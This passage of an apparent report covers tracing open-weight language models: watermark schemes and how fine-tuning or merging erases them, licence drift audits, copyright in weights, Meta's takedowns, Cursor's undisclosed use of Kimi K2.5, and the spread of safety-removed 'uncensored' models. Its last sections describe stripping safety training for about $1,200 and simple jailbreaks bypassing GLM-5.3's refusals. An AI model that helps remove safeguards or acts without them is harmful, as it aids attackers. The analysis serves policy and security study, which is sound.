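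Suppose the table has only two weights, σ is 0.1 and ξ is (0.1, −0.2). One text has a gradient of (3, −4), whose length is 5. Then ψ is (0.3 + 0.8)/0.5, or 2.2, and the p-value is about 0.014. Another text has a gradient of (4, 3), so ψ is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.5, or −0.4, and the p-value is about 0.66. Only the first text shows signs of the watermark. In a real model, the sum covers far more weights, and longer texts give a clearer signal.

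The p-value is exact for one text and a freshly drawn key. But a released model keeps the same key, so texts with similar gradients will tend to score high or low together, and an owner who tests many similar texts can't treat the results as independent. Another difficulty is that an owner who finds a text online usually doesn't have the prompt, as Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenMarkX*. The wrong prompt could weaken the signal, but it wouldn't make false alarms more common, since ξ would still be unconnected to other people's text.

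The noise doesn't slow the model down. More noise makes the watermark easier to detect but can make the text worse. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) detected 99% of watermarked 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B, with a false positive rate of 5%. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) used different settings and a stricter false positive rate of 1%, and detected 85% for the same model and 75% for Mistral 7B. They found it hard to choose which weights to change and by how much.

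### Teaching a model to prefer certain words

A distilled watermark starts with a model that has a watermark added during generation. In a common scheme, a secret rule looks at the previous token and puts a quarter of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the program makes those tokens more likely. The owner then trains a second model to imitate the first one's word choices, and releases the second. To test a text of T tokens, the owner counts the green ones, G:

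z = (G − 0.25T) / √(T × 0.25 × 0.75)

An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green tokens. For a text with 80, z is 30/6.12, or 4.9, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million unwatermarked texts. But the second model learns the rule imperfectly. Xue and colleagues found that a distilled Llama 3 8B used noticeably fewer green tokens than the model it imitated.

OpenStamp, which Bakshi and colleagues published in August 2026, doesn't require training the language model. It changes only the last table of weights, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. The change is the product of three smaller tables:

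ΔW = G S P

P groups contexts by meaning, S uses the group to choose one of 254 green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on that list. A reworded sentence has a similar meaning, so it tends to get the same list. At a false positive rate of 1%, Bakshi and colleagues detected 91% of texts from Llama 2 7B after another model had paraphrased them, compared with 55% for GaussMark.

The owner tests a text by comparing its probability under the watermarked and original models. The test detected at least 99% of watermarked news passages when the text was unaltered. Watermarked Python was harder to detect, because there are fewer ways to write the same code. The usual score of an unwatermarked text depends on who wrote it, so the test doesn't give a valid p-value and the owner has to set a threshold from examples. Bakshi and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on three benchmarks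 for Llama 2 7B. The text did become less predictable, with perplexity rising from 13.1 to 15.9 for one Qwen model and by nearly half for the much smaller SmolLM2.

Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, trains the watermark rule and the language model together, so the rule adapts to patterns the model can learn. The owner keeps the final rule for detection. During training, OpenMark also simulates weight changes that would weaken the watermark, and adjusts the model so that these changes weaken it less. At a 1% false positive rate, the method detected 92% of 200-token texts from Llama 3 8B. When Xue and colleagues watermarked three models separately, each detector flagged 91–92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others'.

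Shorter texts are harder to test. On another model, OpenMark detected 94% of 100-token texts, 72% of 50-token texts and 30% of 25-token texts, which are about the length of a social media post. Each length needed its own threshold, because using the 200-token threshold on 25-token texts would have wrongly flagged 22% of those written by humans.

Even a 1% error rate is too high for checking a whole platform, as it is when searching for undeclared parents. If one post in 1,000 came from the watermarked model, fewer than one in ten flagged posts would have come from it.

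### What survives changes to the model

Gloaguen and colleagues call a watermark durable if it survives the changes users ordinarily make to a model. They tested five watermarks on Llama 2 7B and concluded that none was durable enough. Quantization and pruning did little harm, probably because both are designed to keep the model's outputs the same. GaussMark's detection rate, for example, stayed at 95% or more after 4-bit quantization and at 91% or more after half the weights were pruned. Merging the watermarked model in equal parts with the original lowered the rate to 68%. Fine-tuning all the weights on general web text lowered it to 48% after 500 training steps and 29% after 2,500.

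The merging test is harsher than most real merges, because people usually merge several derivatives of the same release, all of which would carry the watermark.

Xue and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama 3 8B, training it further on maths problems. They compared OpenMark with an ordinary distilled watermark and with a version from Gloaguen and colleagues that avoids the weights most involved in erasing the mark during fine-tuning. Each cell shows the share of watermarked texts detected at false positive rates of 5% and 1%.

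| Change to the model | Distilled | Distilled, selected weights | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.79 |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda) | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
| Equal merge with the original | 0.30 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.28 |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.43 |
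| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.17 |

After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, OpenMark does about twice as well as the others at the stricter rate, but it flags only about 17 of every 100 texts from the copy, compared with about one of every 100 from an unrelated model. That is too weak for judging a single post. It could still be enough to identify a model, because an owner who can query a suspicious service can collect as many texts as needed.

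Gloaguen and colleagues found that a watermark fades fastest on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues saw the same effect after training a copy of Llama 2 7B watermarked with OpenStamp on the Alpaca instruction data. At a false positive rate of 1%, they still detected the watermark in all of the model's news passages, but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. For GaussMark, they detected it in 78% of news passages and 30% of answers. A watermark is therefore likely to be weakest in the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write, so an owner testing a service would probably do better to ask for other kinds.

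In a separate test with up to 2,500 steps of LoRA training on web text, OpenStamp lasted longer than GaussMark and a distilled watermark, though all three weakened. Neither Bakshi and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues compared OpenStamp with OpenMark, so it isn't clear which lasts longer.

Training on more watermarked text makes the watermark more likely to survive fine-tuning. When Xue and colleagues increased OpenMark's training text from 64 million to 160 million tokens, its detection rate after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning rose from 37% to 72%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Perplexity also rose, from 4.2 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unwatermarked model. Gloaguen and colleagues also got a more durable watermark by training a small GPT-2 model on about 9 billion tokens, but doing the same for a large model would be expensive.

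All these figures are for ordinary changes, and someone who sets out to remove a mark can defeat many of the published marks. When a suspect model's weights are available, intrinsic fingerprints are usually better evidence, since some have survived hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Planted marks are more useful when the weights are unavailable.

The marks also have to be in the weights from the first release. An owner can later release a marked version of a model, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so anyone who wants to avoid the mark can use one of those. Bakshi and colleagues say that OpenStamp isn't suitable for models whose original weights are already public. They released watermarked versions of four popular open models, which are therefore useful mainly as demonstrations.

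## Licence terms on derivative models and their enforcement

An owner who has traced a copy to its own weights still has to show that the copier did something wrong. For most open models, that depends on the licence, which permits copying and modification under certain conditions. Developers often drop these conditions when they publish a derivative, and it isn't certain that a court would enforce them.

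### What the main licences require

Meta limited the first LLaMA and its derivatives to noncommercial research, but since Llama 2 it has allowed most commercial uses. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who publishes a derivative must include a copy of the licence, prominently display "Built with Llama", and start the model's name with "Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission.

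The Llama 3.1 licence requires the name of any distributed model built with Llama to begin with "Llama". If every developer followed this rule, the names would record part of each derivative's ancestry. NVIDIA followed it when naming Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek put its own name first in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which it made from Llama 3.1 8B. The rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so a developer may have to use the name without having used any of Meta's weights.

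Meta owns the Llama materials and developers own the changes they make, according to the licence text reproduced in the security company CrowdStrike's product documentation. The developer of a LoRA adapter can therefore choose a licence for the adapter, but publishing it merged with Llama's weights doesn't give the developer the right to replace Meta's terms on those weights.

Meta's policy for Llama 4, reproduced in the public licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, also bans certain uses and requires developers to tell end users about known dangers of their systems. The policy does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to people or companies based in the European Union, although they may use other companies' products that contain the models. An EU-based company that downloads a renamed derivative of one of these models could lack permission without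 knowing it.

If a user breaks the Llama licence, Meta can end it and require the user to delete the weights. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, notes that the agreement doesn't specify whether the user first gets time to fix the problem.

Responsible AI licences (RAIL) typically allow commercial products but prohibit uses such as surveillance or spreading misinformation, and they require anyone who passes on the model to pass on the same prohibitions. The code-writing model StarCoder has such a licence.

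The much looser MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow people to change a model, sell it and keep their changes private, as long as they preserve the copyright notice and licence text. Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. Violations usually consist of leaving out the file that contains the notice and licence text.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K2.5 model under the MIT licence with one added condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A product below the user threshold could therefore earn almost $240 million a year without displaying the name.

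Moonshot tightened its terms for the next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Businesses that sell access to models now need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

### How the terms get lost

A research group at Queen's University in Canada has published three audits of what happens to licences as developers reuse models. The first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected the metadata of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets, then searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. It analysed each program's structure to find code that loaded a model, which excluded mentions in comments. This linked 6,999 models to about 136,000 software projects.

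"From Hugging Face to GitHub: Tracing License Drift in the Open-Source AI Ecosystem" reports that in 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence such as MIT. Applications kept the same type of licence in only 0.4% of cases where the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or RAIL, compared with 6.7% for noncommercial licences and 91.9% for permissive ones.

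Jewitt and colleagues describe the 35.5% as violations, but this probably overstates the number of breaches. Many of these projects download a model from Hugging Face with a line of code and don't contain its weights. The MIT label on such a project covers the programmer's own code. Whether the programmer must also pass on the model's terms depends on the wording of the model's licence, and Llama 4's condition applies to products that contain the model. The figure is better evidence that the next developer will see an MIT label with no sign of the model's restrictions. Many of the conflicts would also be easy to fix, since the researchers' program could suggest a compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of cases.

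The second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences. It traced 124,278 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that used the model. In 28,724 chains, all three were labelled MIT, Apache or BSD. The researchers downloaded the licence files, notices and introductory pages and checked whether they contained the text that those licences require people to preserve.

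| | Number checked | Had both licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

On Hugging Face, 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text, which accounted for most of the failures. Their publishers had chosen "MIT" or "Apache 2.0" in the model card's metadata but added no licence file. Large organisations did no better, with only 1.5% of their models and datasets meeting both requirements. Earlier studies cited by Jewitt and colleagues found incomplete licensing in 7–15% of packages on three major software registries.

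Of the applications that used a model with a proper notice, only 5.75% preserved the notice. The researchers warn that reuse without the required texts may fall outside the licence, leaving the user with no permission. Courts have sometimes enforced such conditions. A court in Milan, for example, held that a company had retroactively lost its BSD licence by ignoring the conditions.

A publisher who chose the MIT label would probably struggle to sue someone for relying on it. Users face more risk when the label came from someone who didn't own the material. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label without the authors' permission. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. An Apache label on a rehosted Llama derivative has the same weakness, because the uploader can't give away rights that belong to Meta.

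The books example comes from the third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which followed seven categories of licence through 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of these had no identifiable licence. When the dataset had no identifiable licence, the model trained on it still had one 88.8% of the time.

One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, which is labelled with an Apache licence. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three others have share-alike licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. The researchers found 1,656 applications that use the model.

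Among chains with a licence at every stage, permissive terms were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Terms in every other category that imposes obligations were kept less than 7% of the time. Applications dropped AI-specific licences especially often. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had their own licence, 314 had a different type of licence from StarCoder's.

Across all models with AI-specific licences, 4.2% of steps from model to application kept a licence in that category, about ten times the rate in the first audit. Unlike the first sample, the later one included only models with declared training data, which Jewitt and colleagues put at 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. Both retention rates are low enough that the difference hardly matters to a rights holder, but neither is a reliable estimate for the whole site.

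A few datasets also heavily influence the chain counts. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs, has no declared licence and led to 243 models and 1,709 applications. The most reused tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the steps from a dataset without a licence to a model with one. A model's developer may not need permission to use a dataset if the training counts as fair use, which US courts decide case by case.

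None of the audits measured licence changes between base models and their fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues did, and found a changed licence on about 15% of declared links. Sorting licences into categories can also hide the loss of a condition. For example, ScanCode LicenseDB classes the modified MIT licence of Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, as permissive, so a developer who replaced it with plain MIT would drop the naming condition without changing the category.

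### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright lets an owner stop people from copying a work, even if they never agreed to anything. If copyright covers model weights, anyone who copies or alters them needs permission, and the licence's conditions apply to every model derived from them. If it doesn't, the licence binds at most the people who accepted it.

US copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity, regardless of effort or expense. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work with a machine as its sole author can't be registered. A training program set LLaMA's weights by adjusting billions of numbers to reduce prediction errors, and nobody at Meta chose the value of any particular weight. Copyright doesn't protect a method or the results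 that follow from it mechanically.

There is a reasonable case that copyright does protect LLaMA's weights. People chose the training texts, decided how much of each to include and designed the model, and copyright can protect a creative selection. US law also defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to produce a result. It protects machine code even though most of it is generated by a compiler, which translates source code. Weights control what a computer does in a somewhat similar way.

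The comparison with compilers is weaker than it appears. A compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, so the machine code still expresses that person's choices. No one wrote a document that training then translated into LLaMA's weights. The argument from selection is better, particularly for a small fine-tune whose developers wrote every example by hand. But it may support copyright in the collection of examples and not in the weights trained on it, especially if the developers chose the examples only because they improved the model's scores.

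European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to make. It covers collections of independent items that people can look up individually. A single weight means nothing without the others, so a model also fits this definition poorly.

Several courts have considered what weights contain. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US judge rejected the claim that LLaMA itself was an infringing adaptation of the authors' books. According to Knowing Machines' summary of the case, the judge regarded the models as software that creates abstract mathematical relationships. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of Stable Diffusion weren't an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights didn't store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that weights could contain copies of song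 lyrics that a model had memorised.

These cases were about other people's rights in the training material. None decided whether a developer owns the weights, and that question still seems open. The Kadrey description could support either side, since copyright usually protects software but doesn't protect mathematical relationships. If other courts follow the Munich decision, someone who rehosts a model could infringe the songwriters' rights, whatever rights the developer has.

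If copyright does protect weights, a lineage test would be important evidence. An owner would have to show that the defendant copied the work and took a substantial part of what copyright protects. Zhu and colleagues' p-values could help show copying, and Bin Adil and Aamir's estimates of the proportions in a merge could help show how much was taken, but a court would still have to decide how large a share is substantial.

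### Contracts and copies from third parties

A licence can also be a contract. Suppose Meta gives a researcher the weights of the first LLaMA on condition that the researcher doesn't share them. The researcher posts them as a torrent, and a company downloads them from there. Meta could sue the researcher for breach of contract without proving that it owns copyright in the weights, provided it could find out who had leaked them. The company never made an agreement with Meta, so Meta would need another legal basis to sue it, such as copyright.

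Later Llama licences apply to anyone who uses the model, whether or not they clicked to accept. These terms are more likely to bind someone who downloads the weights from Meta than someone who downloads a derivative labelled Apache from a stranger's account. US courts generally look for evidence that users had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them, and a rehosted copy may give no notice. The lost licence labels that the audits found therefore make the contract harder to enforce, even if users of the final model could easily have found the original terms by checking its ancestry.

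The second difficulty is that US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A defendant could argue that Meta can't use a contract to forbid copying that copyright law allows. Meta could answer that displaying "Built with Llama" or avoiding certain uses is a separate promise, and that a contract binds only the parties to it. The outcome may differ by clause. Even a successful claim might bring little money, because it is hard to calculate what a company lost because another developer misnamed a model.

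Trade secret law might help a company after its weights leak, since it can cover people who knew that someone had obtained them improperly. It helps less once the weights are public, and it doesn't help a company that published them itself.

### Meta's takedown notices

An owner can often get a copy removed without settling any of these questions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website isn't liable for infringing material that its users upload if it follows certain rules, which include removing material after a valid complaint. This gives the website a good reason to comply even when it isn't sure the complaint is right. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes keeping this protection from liability as important to the company.

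The user can object by filing a counter-notice. GitHub then waits 10–14 days and restores the material unless the owner has started legal action, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

Meta began sending complaints soon after LLaMA leaked. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted the wording of one, which described a user's copy as "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Delangue also warned people not to upload the weights.

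The best documented complaint is dated 20 March 2023. In it, OpSec Online, acting for Meta, asked GitHub to remove Shawn Presser's llama-dl repository and take action against the account. The repository held a script that downloaded LLaMA from a storage service outside GitHub. The notice accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property, wording broad enough to cover a script.

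OpSec also wrote that it had reviewed a representative number of forks, which are other users' copies of a repository, and believed that all or most of them infringed too. The network had more than 100 repositories, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403, including the original, without checking each one.

The notice listed the address of llama-dl and a link to Meta's announcement of LLaMA as evidence. It contained no comparison of files or explanation of why copyright should cover weights. OpSec declared under penalty of perjury that it was authorised to act for the owner of the right at issue, but stated only a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised.

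The owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that the material didn't qualify for copyright. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta doesn't appear to have taken the matter further, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a report by Business Insider. GitHub ordinarily restores material after a counter-notice if the complainant doesn't sue in time, so the outcome doesn't show who was right. Meta may have doubted its claim to the weights. It may also have seen that someone else's script was a poor test case, or that a lawsuit wouldn't bring the weights back.

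The notice temporarily removed a convenient set of directions to the leaked weights. GitHub had no control over the torrent, the storage service or the copies people had already made, and the weights continued to circulate.

Meta has also acted against published derivatives. According to AI-Radar, it emailed a legal notice in May 2026 to an open-source project that had released modified Llama models, and the project removed them from the repositories it controlled. Because the project complied, no court had to consider whether Meta's licence was enforceable. The removal would not have affected other people's copies of the models.

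### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement described the model's performance and price but didn't mention that it was based on another company's model. Customers could use it only through Cursor's service, so nobody outside the company could compare its weights with those of other models.

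Within hours, a developer posting as Fynn had identified the base model. Fynn routed the tool's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw the model name `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection. Cursor soon blocked it again.

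Yulun Du, head of pretraining at Moonshot, cited a second piece of evidence, that Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's. An outsider can test for this by sending a service unusual text and checking how many tokens it counts. A match is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can reuse Kimi's tokenizer without its weights. A name can also be misleading, but Cursor had no obvious reason to call an unrelated model Kimi in its own internal traffic. Together, the name and the tokenizer made a strong case that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

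Cursor confirmed the same day that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

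Cursor later gave a fuller account in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It had compared several base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, knew programming and tracked a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both stages changed Kimi's existing weights, so Composer 2 is a derivative in the same sense as Alpaca, though it was trained much more. Cursor's share of the total computing doesn't affect this, and Kimi's licence makes no exception for heavily modified versions.

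Whether Cursor broke the licence is less clear. The blog WhyOps estimated Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month and noted that "Kimi K2.5" appeared nowhere in the product. Cursor would pass the licence's threshold of $20 million a month even if that estimate were seven times too high. Du publicly asked a Cursor co-founder why the company wasn't respecting the licence. Two other Moonshot employees also raised the problem and then deleted their posts.

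On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor may never have had to display the name if that agreement replaced the public licence, but the condition could still have applied if the agreement covered only access to Fireworks' computers. The statement doesn't make clear which was the case, and VentureBeat concluded that Cursor might not originally have met the attribution requirement.

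Moonshot, which could enforce the condition, publicly approved of what Cursor had done. The exposure led Cursor to promise to name its base model next time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 as well.

The base model's Chinese origin later became a concern separate from the licence. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor had told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out these models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

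### The evidence used so far

Meta's complaint about llama-dl began with the word "llama", which Presser had put in the title of a public repository, and the Cursor case began with the word "kimi", which Cursor had left in its traffic. Fynn told Cursor to "at least rename the model ID." Neither accuser had to rely on a statistical test of ancestry, and each could have been much less successful if the name had been different.

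Comparisons of weights have been more convincing when the accused company confirmed the result, as Naver did, than when it denied copying, as Huawei did over Pangu. Even with a perfect test of ancestry, an owner would still have to prove other facts. To enforce Kimi K2.5's naming condition, Moonshot would need to know a product's revenue or number of users, what its interface displays, and whether the company behind it has a separate agreement. Under a RAIL licence, the owner would need evidence of how somebody used the model, which can't be found in the weights. Llama's naming rule is easier to check for a public derivative, because the model's name is on its page and a comparison of weights can show whether it came from Llama.

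## Models with safety training removed, and their redistribution

Many licences forbid harmful uses of a model, and safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, notes that other people can cheaply remove that training once the weights are public. Publishers often call the resulting derivatives "uncensored". Hugging Face users have published thousands of them, and other users have republished many in smaller formats. Comparing weights can usually link such a model to its official parent, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses anything.

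### Originals and redistributed copies

The most detailed count of models with safety training removed comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and reviewed everything posted by 15 accounts already known for such models. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories consisted of 3,471 original safety-removed models, 8,164 redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

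A model counted as an original if its publisher had deliberately altered its safety behaviour. A redistribution was a compressed copy of an existing safety-removed model, usually meant to run on ordinary computers. The study counted repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and the researchers didn't measure how often it was wrong. They would also have missed a safety-removed model if its name and description gave no sign of the change, unless it came from one of the 15 accounts.

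At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of these published only one. The 22 most active accounts published 31% of the originals, though the extra attention to known publishers may have raised that share. Redistribution was much more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed models, but three of them made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. The owner of one of these three accounts claims to belong to the team behind another. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also redistributed models.

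The main redistributors may not care much whether a model refuses. The largest takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions with users. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which appear in the study.

Each original had an average of 2.4 redistributions, but a few publishers' models had far more. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. Without that account, the average falls to about 1.9.

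Publishers also released originals faster after November 2025, when an automated tool made the work much easier. The rate rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool accounted for roughly 54% of the later models, but production by other means also rose, to about 155 a month.

An earlier study, Sokhansanj's Uncensored AI in the Wild (2025), profiled 8,608 safety-removed models on Hugging Face. The top 5% of producers made 60% of them, according to 10a Labs' summary. The models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a publisher's "uncensored" label is only a rough guide to what a model will do.

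### When an original disappears

A compressed copy contains everything needed to run the model, so it keeps working after the original's page is gone. The copies are also spread across accounts, file formats and websites. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce the supply, and that action against a few large redistributors would affect much more of it.

One of the three largest redistributors, which had published 936 of the copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. The study describes these copies as persisting elsewhere, but it doesn't count how many of them people can still download. That count would be the best test of its conclusion, since a model that only the missing account had converted might now be hard to find.

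Taking a model down also damages the record of ancestry, because a copy's model card may name a parent whose own card is gone. The researchers couldn't identify the original base of 6.3% of the repositories, mostly compressed copies with custom names and no recorded parent. Comparing weights could fill many of these gaps.

People sometimes re-upload removed models and disguise their purpose. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media found that users had uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, apparently trying to hide what they were for. Researchers had kept a list of the deleted models and their file hashes, which can identify exact copies under new names.

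The copies matter because they are the versions most developers can easily use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended a safety-removed model, and one family of models appeared in 30% of them. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before the jump in new models, around the time a popular program for running models made them easier to install. The timing suggests that convenience mattered more than the number of models available, although general interest in AI applications was also growing.

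The researchers classified 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest category, at 37% of all projects. The researchers classified projects by purpose and didn't measure whether anyone had used them to commit a crime.

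### Hugging Face's policy

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published by the news site Transformer on 11 November. Many were still there in November. The total is lower than 10a Labs' count, probably because it includes only models with particular tags.

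The company's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", in the wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, but it doesn't ban models just because their safety training has been removed. A model that will write malware on request may have been published for fiction writers or for people who dislike being refused. Whether it breaks the policy therefore depends largely on its intended purpose, and the main evidence of that is usually the publisher's own description.

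In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The developer who made that version had another safety-removed version on the site, with no such phrase in its name. It stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The developer claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If both versions behave alike, only one was removed because of its name, which a publisher can change in seconds.

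A model's purpose doesn't fully explain Hugging Face's decisions about which models to remove either. Stokel-Walker found other models still on the site that their publishers openly promoted for offensive hacking. One publisher claimed to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

Another clause reproduced by ConductAtlas lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the listed categories as machine learning develops. But in *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company argued that models need more in-depth analysis than static content. A moderator can read a text file, but has to run a model to learn what it will produce, and can try only a small fraction of the possible requests.

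GitHub has a similar problem with security tools that both attackers and defenders use. It allows them but may restrict access, usually by requiring a login, when someone is using the site to deliver malware. It doesn't try to remove every copy permanently. This approach works better against an attack in progress than against the use of a model, because people who have downloaded a model no longer need the site.

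### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for a model in this position. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. In one test, the models had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for known bugs in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*. This difference could easily be due to chance.

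On a harder test with 100 tasks that required taking full control of an open-source program, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor and an earlier Claude model scored zero. In a separate trial, a researcher spent less than an hour supervising GLM-5.3 while it worked for a day on a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

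Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk reports that removing the safeguards altogether cost about $1,200, and the altered model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A copy with the safeguards already removed saves an attacker that expense and some effort. But since the official version's safeguards were already easy to get around, taking down the altered copies would still leave attackers with most of the model's abilities.

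Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells models whose weights it keeps private, so it has an interest in the result. Two other groups reached compatible conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

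### The dispute over hosting them

George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, argues that open models now make nearly the best capabilities available "to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He objects to offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed, because this also equips people who wouldn't have removed them themselves. 10a Labs found that new applications appeared after installation became easy, which gives his argument some support.

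The developer of a widely used tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The developer also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the dispute. There is little evidence either way, because nobody knows who most of the users are. But Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

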